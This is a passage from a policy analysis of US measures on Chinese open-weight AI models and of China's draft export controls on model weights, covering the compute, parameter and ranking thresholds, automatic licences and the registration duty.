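Disclosure would have the same difficulty. The Straits Times reported in November that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The plan was meant to embarrass companies into avoiding the models, without new restrictions, and it was unclear whether it had much support inside the administration. The Republican chairs of two House committees have already written to ask about such use at Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service; DoorDash, which routes some internal tasks through Kimi; and Anysphere,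 whose Composer 2 coding model is based on Kimi.

### The case for restriction and the case for using the models

*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in detail that Chinese models threaten national security. CNAS argues that the government should judge models by what they can do, because a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous whether or not an American one is better. It also fears that widespread use of Chinese models would give Beijing leverage over countries and companies that came to depend on them, and would spread the Chinese Communist Party's views and any security flaws in the models.

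The argument about abilities is sound, but it applies equally to American open-weight models. A criminal can download Muse Spark Open as easily as K3. The argument about leverage is weaker for downloaded models than for hosted ones, because Beijing cannot switch off a copy that an American company has already downloaded. The company might still depend on Moonshot for the next version, and MiniMax and Moonshot have both tightened their terms.

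CNAS makes six recommendations, none of them a ban, including publishing a risk assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese release, issuing security alerts, and setting testing standards for cloud companies that host the models. When CNAS wrote, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments, each weeks or months after the release. Faster testing would help companies choose between Chinese models as well as avoid them, so it would be useful even to people who oppose restrictions.

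Price is the main reason companies give for using Chinese models. Hürriyet Daily News' *US-China battle sees some companies choose Chinese* quotes an anonymous American entrepreneur whose business saves $400,000 a year with Qwen and who thinks most applications don't need cutting-edge ability. According to the National Law Review, Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026. This figure overstates their share of the whole market, because many large customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

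The threat of restrictions already discourages some companies from using Chinese models. Mark Barton, chief technology officer of OMNIUX, told AFP that he was considering Qwen but worried that the government might sanction Alibaba after he had built on it. Officials can therefore get some of the effect of a ban without imposing one, though cautious firms end up paying more than their competitors.

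Companies on both sides of the debate have commercial interests at stake. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed an open letter against regulating open weights. Many other signatories also had something to gain, including Microsoft and Google, which sell access to open models.

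A ban on Chinese models would do little to stop criminals, who could keep using the copies they have. It would also have denied Hugging Face the model it used to investigate the break-in to its servers. The harm to law-abiding companies would depend on how good the alternatives are. If Meta, Arcee and others publish American models that are as capable and cheap as the Chinese ones, officials will find the Chinese models easier to restrict, and companies may switch without being told to.

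### The rule on overseas computing

The strongest measure the government had adopted by early December 2026 targets the training of future models. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* describes how Chinese companies had avoided limits on importing advanced chips by renting them in other countries. The new rule restricts these rentals. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and some other countries must identify their users. Exporters need additional licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. Kratsios said Moonshot had used GB300 chips in Thailand.

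VOA reported on 3 December that the rule had taken effect on 19 November and covered data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing. The rule may already be delaying releases. Z.ai had planned GLM-5.5 for November, but the model was late, and one source told Reuters the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or beyond. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all access to overseas computing.

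Slower releases would lengthen the capability lag. If a Moonshot model trailed closed ones by six months at launch, it would be a year behind when its successor arrived six months later, or 18 months behind if the successor took a year. Other developers might fill the gap, including those with more access to Chinese chips. Chan expects the American lead to widen in the near term, but he thinks the pressure could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

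The administration has been more cautious about direct action against Chinese AI companies. The Straits Times reported in November that officials had still taken no punitive action, despite Bessent's threat in July. Relations with Beijing may be part of the reason. Trump suggested in November that Lutnick might have delayed export restrictions in a separate chip case to avoid a "blow up" between the two countries. The computing rule also gives some data centres that already serve Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and the Commerce Department will decide each request individually.

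## China: open release under draft export controls

American rules can slow the training of future Chinese models, but China's government has more direct power over whether developers publish the weights. On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed requiring an export licence for the weights of the country's largest and highest-ranked models. Open releases would get the licence automatically. The proposal was still a draft on 20 November, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin. A temporary rule has required exporters to register such exports since the day of the announcement.

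### Why Chinese developers publish weights

Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at around 10^26 FLOP, five times as much. A company short of chips for training is usually short of chips for serving customers too. If it publishes the weights, hosts in other countries can run the model on their own chips. The company may earn nothing from those hosts' customers, but it might not have been able to serve them anyway.

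Open weights also help Chinese companies find users abroad. ChinaTalk argues that these companies gained foreign users' trust by publishing their weights and architectures, and gave up revenue to do it. A foreign company that would never send its data to a server in Beijing may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. Foreign developers can also build on the weights. Developers in Singapore based Sea-Lion V4, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Alibaba's Qwen, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026).

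People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, presents open models as a national success. It cites a government count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide. It also reports that Chinese models processed 119.1 trillion tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter in the week of 9–15 November, or about 17 trillion a day, and led there for the 29th week in a row. The same article puts total daily use in China at over 500 trillion tokens, about 30 times as much, so OpenRouter is a small market by comparison, though useful for publicity.

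Competition at home makes it hard for any one company to stop releasing weights. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent have all published theirs, and a start-up that kept a similar model closed would be asking developers to pay for something its rivals give away. MiniMax had to improve its licence terms after users complained. A company with a clear lead faces less of this pressure, which may be why the conditions on Kimi K3 were stricter than those on weaker models.

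People's Daily lists hosted inference, platforms for AI agents and paid fine-tuning as ways to earn money from an open model. These businesses work best if customers come to the developer rather than another host, which helps explain licence terms like Kimi K3's.

### Official support for openness and for control

The government has encouraged open release too. In his keynote speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He described AI as a rare, historic opportunity for economic growth.

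Xi has also treated control over technology as a matter of security. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, he said that intellectual property protection "weighs on national security" and that China had to protect the core technologies it had developed itself. A government can favour giving away most models while keeping the few things that rivals would struggle to reproduce, but the two positions conflict when a company wants to publish its best model.

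Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* cites reports that, in the month of Xi's speech, regulators and the main Chinese AI companies were already discussing graded export controls on frontier models. The controls would cover sending weights abroad and moving core training data across the border. No draft was public yet. When the Commerce Ministry announced its proposal in October, it said it had consulted major companies beforehand, so some developers probably had a good idea of what it would contain.

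The proposal would add to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted, which the ministries have revised regularly since 2001. In August 2020 they added two AI-related technologies, one for personalised recommendations and one for interactive interfaces. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the additions followed the first Trump administration's threat to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The listing gave Beijing a say over a sale that included the recommendation algorithm.

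In a Q&A reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Commerce Ministry gave two main reasons for the proposed AI entries. It wanted to keep AI safe and controllable, because terrorists or other hostile groups could use some of the technology to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems. It also wanted to encourage open source and cooperation. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* gave a third reason, to prevent core technologies from leaving the country. The draft's details fit this third reason better than the first.

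### What the draft would prohibit and restrict

Announcement No. 48 lists 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, the draft would prohibit the export of six of the AI technologies and restrict the other 17. A company could export a restricted technology only with a licence. The table groups the AI entries by subject.

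| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Generating and disguising malicious code that could attack critical systems | Finding vulnerabilities with AI |
| Training data | Models trained on "core data" | Models trained on "important data" |
| Agents | High-performance agents for infrastructure, defence or core government work | Planning, tool use and cooperation between agents |
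| Detecting fakes | Certain systems for checking data that crosses China's border | Other highly accurate detectors |
| Large models | None | Weights, source code and other core technology of leading models |
| Speech and language | None | Voice identification, and translation of Chinese and minority languages |
| Hardware | None | Design of certain AI and memory chips, and technology for clusters of over 10,000 AI chips |

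Most entries apply only above a technical threshold. The ministry says that companies could still export the great majority of AI technology freely.

None of the AI entries covers technology that is already in the public domain, for instance through open-source release or an academic paper. Automatic licences for new open releases would be available only for restricted technology. A developer could not get any licence to publish technology on the prohibited list that was not already in the public domain.

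This difference matters most for cyber ability. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai held back for two weeks in August because of its hacking skills, is already public and would stay outside the controls. If Z.ai had finished it after the draft became law, officials would have had to decide how to classify a general-purpose model that can both find flaws and exploit them. It would have qualified for an automatic licence as a tool for finding vulnerabilities, but been illegal to export as a tool for generating malicious code. Z.ai described the model as better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which could have helped it argue for the automatic licence.

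The decision would also depend on how officials tested the model. A model that refuses to write malicious code might stay below the threshold if tested as supplied, even though an attacker could remove the refusals. Worst-case testing like OpenAI's on gpt-oss would be a better basis for the decision, but it would put more models on the prohibited list, so developers have an incentive to argue for testing the unaltered version.

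### Core data and important data

Two of the entries depend on a model's training data. Chinese law sorts sensitive data into levels. Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, describes core data as data that could pose a "particularly serious threat" to political security, the economy, social order or the public interest if leaked. Important data is one level down. The Straits Times reports that the cyberspace regulator defines it broadly, as information that might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if leaked.

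Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these entries can apply even if the data never leaves China. If a company trains a model on restricted geological surveys and sends the weights to a customer in Chile, the weights could need a licence even if the surveys stay in China, because the model may have learned from them. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, since language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word.

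The draft makes two exceptions for important data. One covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other covers models in which important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, but only if the developer meets three further conditions:

- The data does not substantially improve the model's ability to help with research on core technologies in the field.
- The developer has taken the necessary security measures.
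- The model does not reproduce the data in its answers.

A limit of 0.1% allows a lot of text. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens in its main run. If officials measured the share in tokens, 0.1% would be 28.5 billion, or about 285,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. The condition about core technologies is therefore likely to be more restrictive than the percentage limit.

Outsiders can't apply either data test to GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, because neither developer has published its training data. Developers may not find it easy either, because they would have to search trillions of tokens, many of them from the web, for documents that the authorities regard as important.

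### The three tests for large models

The entry with the most direct effect on open-weight developers covers the core technology of leading models. This includes the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), the underlying source code, the architecture, and methods for faster training and inference. A model falls under the entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
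- It has at least two trillion parameters, which for practical purposes means weights.
- It is among the world's top ten in certain rankings at the time of export.

The Straits Times reports that the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on important data. ChinaTalk and both law firms treat the data entry and the capability entry as separate. Their reading seems more reliable because they worked through the individual entries, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal state that a model outside the data entry can still fall under the capability entry.

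The compute test uses the same threshold, 10^26 FLOP, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the US export rule of January 2025 and a California law. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October 2026. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

The size test therefore has much more effect for now. Citing Epoch AI, ChinaTalk names four Chinese models since mid-2024 that pass it: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so more will follow. Size is a suitable measure for Chinese models because developers with few chips tend to build mixture-of-experts models, which look much smaller when officials count operations instead of parameters.

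But developers choose the size of their models, and ChinaTalk notes that a company could design one just below two trillion. Distilling a very large private model into a smaller one for release would also get around the limit, as it does with the EU's compute threshold.

The ranking test is the hardest to predict. It refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, without naming any. The open-ended list of possible measures includes overall performance, specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency. Colville suggests that Artificial Analysis, OpenRouter and the sites where people vote on models' answers might all count. If officials used three organisations and each ranked models on all five measures, there would be 15 lists with 150 places in total.

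The ranking test would have some odd consequences. A model could need a licence because it was unusually safe or cheap to train, even if it was mediocre at everything else. A developer that published the weights on launch day might avoid the test, because an unreleased model may not appear in any ranking. A developer that offered the model as a hosted service first, as Moonshot did with K3, would give the ranking organisations time to evaluate it before the weights were released. The test would then be more likely to affect developers who stage their releases, although staging is the more cautious approach.

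### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Both models are already public, so their published weights would be outside the controls whatever the tests showed. Applying the tests to them is still the best way to see how the draft would treat similar future models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | About 7% of the threshold in GLM-5's main training | Not thought to reach it |
| Two trillion parameters | 0.75 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
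| World top ten | Depends on the ranking | Depends on the ranking |

K3 clearly passes the size test, and one test is enough. A new model like it would need a licence.

GLM-5.2 is well below the first two limits, at least by the usual method of counting. The estimate for GLM-5's main training counts only the weights that each token uses. An official who counted all the weights would get 1.3 × 10^26 operations and wrongly conclude that the model was over the limit. To prevent this error, the final rule would need to specify the counting method. It would also need to specify whether the total includes reinforcement learning, failed experiments and the compute used to generate training data.

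Counting weights is simpler, but published counts can be slightly inaccurate. Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 is about 1.2% lower than the number of weights in the files. This doesn't affect the result for GLM-5.2, but with the same gap, a model advertised at 1.98 trillion weights would have just over two trillion.

Whether GLM-5.2 meets the ranking test depends on which ranking officials use. In June 2026 it came second in the world on a web development leaderboard. If officials accepted that as a ranking of specialised ability, GLM-5.2 would have been a restricted model on the day of its release, even with 38% of the parameters the size test requires. If they considered only overall ability, they would have had to choose among several indexes that often rank models differently. Z.ai could not have determined from the draft whether the model would be restricted.

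The public-domain exclusion covers only what a developer has made public. Z.ai has not published its training code or data, and it may have better methods for running GLM-5.2 than the ones it has shared. It could need a licence to sell any of these to a company in Malaysia, even though anyone there can download the weights. The same could apply to a privately fine-tuned version of a leading model.

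### Six ways to reach a customer abroad

The Commerce Ministry says the basic question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Letting a foreigner use a model doesn't move the technology if the weights stay on the developer's servers. The table shows how the draft would treat different ways of supplying a restricted model.

| Way of supplying the model | Treatment under the draft |
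|---|---|
| Hosted service, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| First open release of the weights | Automatic licence |
| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Weights sent to one customer abroad | Ordinary licence |

Under the draft controls, Moonshot could publish a new model's weights worldwide with an automatic licence. But it would apparently need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse, to send the same files to a single bank in Frankfurt, even under a contract that forbade the bank to share them.

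This makes more sense as a way to stop foreign companies from quietly acquiring Chinese technology while letting Chinese models spread and win users. It makes little sense as a precaution against misuse, because the bank is identifiable and has a reason to keep the files secure, whereas anyone can download an open model. It could also push some developers to publish their weights, because that would be easier than licensing them privately. A developer that preferred to keep its model closed could avoid both kinds of licence by serving foreign customers over the internet.

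The exclusion for lightweight versions is also unclear. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that the ministry has not defined the term and that a company can't rely on calling its product an on-device model. A small model on a phone presumably qualifies. Volunteers have compressed GLM-5.2 to 238 gigabytes, which fits on an expensive workstation. Colville thinks the exclusion might extend to self-contained servers that companies sell with a model installed, although these give the customer something close to the full model.

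It is unclear how automatic the licences would be. The ministry describes a process in which a company reports an export and can then go ahead almost at once. Colville writes that China has no established procedure like this for technology. It has issued automatic licences for goods since 2004, and those usually take ten working days. A two-week wait would be tolerable for most releases, and Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3 for about that long. The wait would be more of a problem for a company trying to publish before a rival.

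Colville thinks the priority is to monitor releases, not to obstruct them, which seems right given how much official praise open models receive. But the licence would let the ministries delay or block a release if their priorities changed, though only before publication. China already used slow licensing in 2025 to restrict supplies of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

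### The registration duty already in force

The licences and prohibitions were still proposals in November, but the registration duty took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue whose draft came with a temporary registration system, and thinks the ministries want better data before deciding what to license.

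etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) sets out the terms. Exporters of any technology on the draft list must register before they do one of the following:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad
- license technology in China for use abroad
- let the owner or controller of the technology become a foreign entity
- export it in some other way that the Commerce Ministry specifies

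Exports begun but not completed by 16 October also count. The company has to describe itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the deal.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal cite the licensing of model weights as an example of the second case. They also stress that registering is different from getting permission. Under the draft, a company that licenses restricted weights to a foreign customer must tell the ministry but doesn't yet have to wait for a licence. It still has to check whether the existing catalogue covers the technology.

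The third case resembles Meta's December 2025 agreement to buy Manus, a start-up founded in China that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and it was reversed. ChinaTalk expects that under the final rules a similar sale would need an export licence, even if the company had moved its headquarters.

It is less clear what a developer must do before an open release. Publishing new weights under the MIT licence gives people abroad permission to use them, which looks like the second case. The weights are not in the public domain until the developer uploads them, so the exclusion for public technology doesn't obviously cover the upload. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk says may refer to open-source releases. But a developer filling it in would have no recipient to name, and would list every country as the destination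 and zero as the expected value. Akin considers it unsettled which activities companies must register.

The draft export controls don't change what the MIT licence permits. The duty falls on the exporter, so a programmer in Brazil who downloads a Chinese model has nothing to register. The promise of "no regional limits" on GLM-5.2 is as reliable as it was in June, but a promise about Z.ai's next model would depend partly on the ministries.

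### Releases after the announcement

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin still described the catalogue as a proposal and noted that the government had not released all the details of the automatic licences.

Chinese developers kept publishing in the meantime. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, a system that lets models answer more requests at lower cost. DeepInfer isn't a model, but the draft also covers methods for faster inference if they belong to a leading model. Colville points out that DeepInfer supports DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, then the most used model on OpenRouter. If that ranking makes V4.1 Flash a leading model, DeepInfer might have needed a licence under the final rules. ChinaTalk wondered whether DeepSeek had cleared the release with the ministry.

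DeepSeek and MiniMax have since reportedly registered with the ministry. If so, the interim duty affects how companies prepare their exports, though registration is much weaker evidence of whether they changed the models.

Moonshot's next release is the clearest evidence that the draft has not stopped large open models. On 21 November People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, reported that the company had published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and called it the largest open model in the world. It must therefore have at least as many weights as K3, which puts it far over the two-trillion limit. The newspaper treated the release as an achievement, which would be surprising if the leadership wanted such releases to end.

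The models' capabilities may be changing more than their availability. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the attack abilities of recent models, including Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The companies have a good reason to do this under the draft, because a model that counted as malicious-code technology could not get a licence for open release. They also could have made the changes in response to the announcement, since both models came out about a month after it and developers can change a model's behaviour in post-training within weeks. The July talks may have given them more time.

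Other explanations are just as plausible. Z.ai's experience in August had shown that a model's strong hacking skills could delay its release and bring unwelcome attention. British and American officials had tested K3's ability to attack networks, and the US government was threatening Moonshot with sanctions. A company in that position might well decide that a model worse at hacking would cause it less trouble, regardless of what the Chinese government did.

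Comparing the two cyber entries could help separate these explanations. The draft would prohibit the export of malicious-code technology but only restrict vulnerability-finding technology, which defenders need. If developers were responding to the draft, they would mainly cut malicious-code ability and keep the ability to find vulnerabilities. If they wanted to avoid bad publicity generally, they would probably cut both. Anyone with the hardware could run this comparison on K3 and K3.1 Pro, since Moonshot has published the weights of both.

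Alibaba's cloud business is a better explanation than the draft rules for its reported decision to withhold the weights of its flagship Qwen model. The company runs one of China's largest cloud businesses and has a commercial reason to make customers come to it for its best model. It would have that reason without any export controls, but American limits on overseas computing make the revenue more useful by raising the cost of training the next model. Under the draft rules, Alibaba could get an automatic licence to publish the weights, as long as the model was not on the prohibited list. A hosted service would not need even that licence, however, and a company planning models of up to 10 trillion parameters might prefer to avoid the licensing system.
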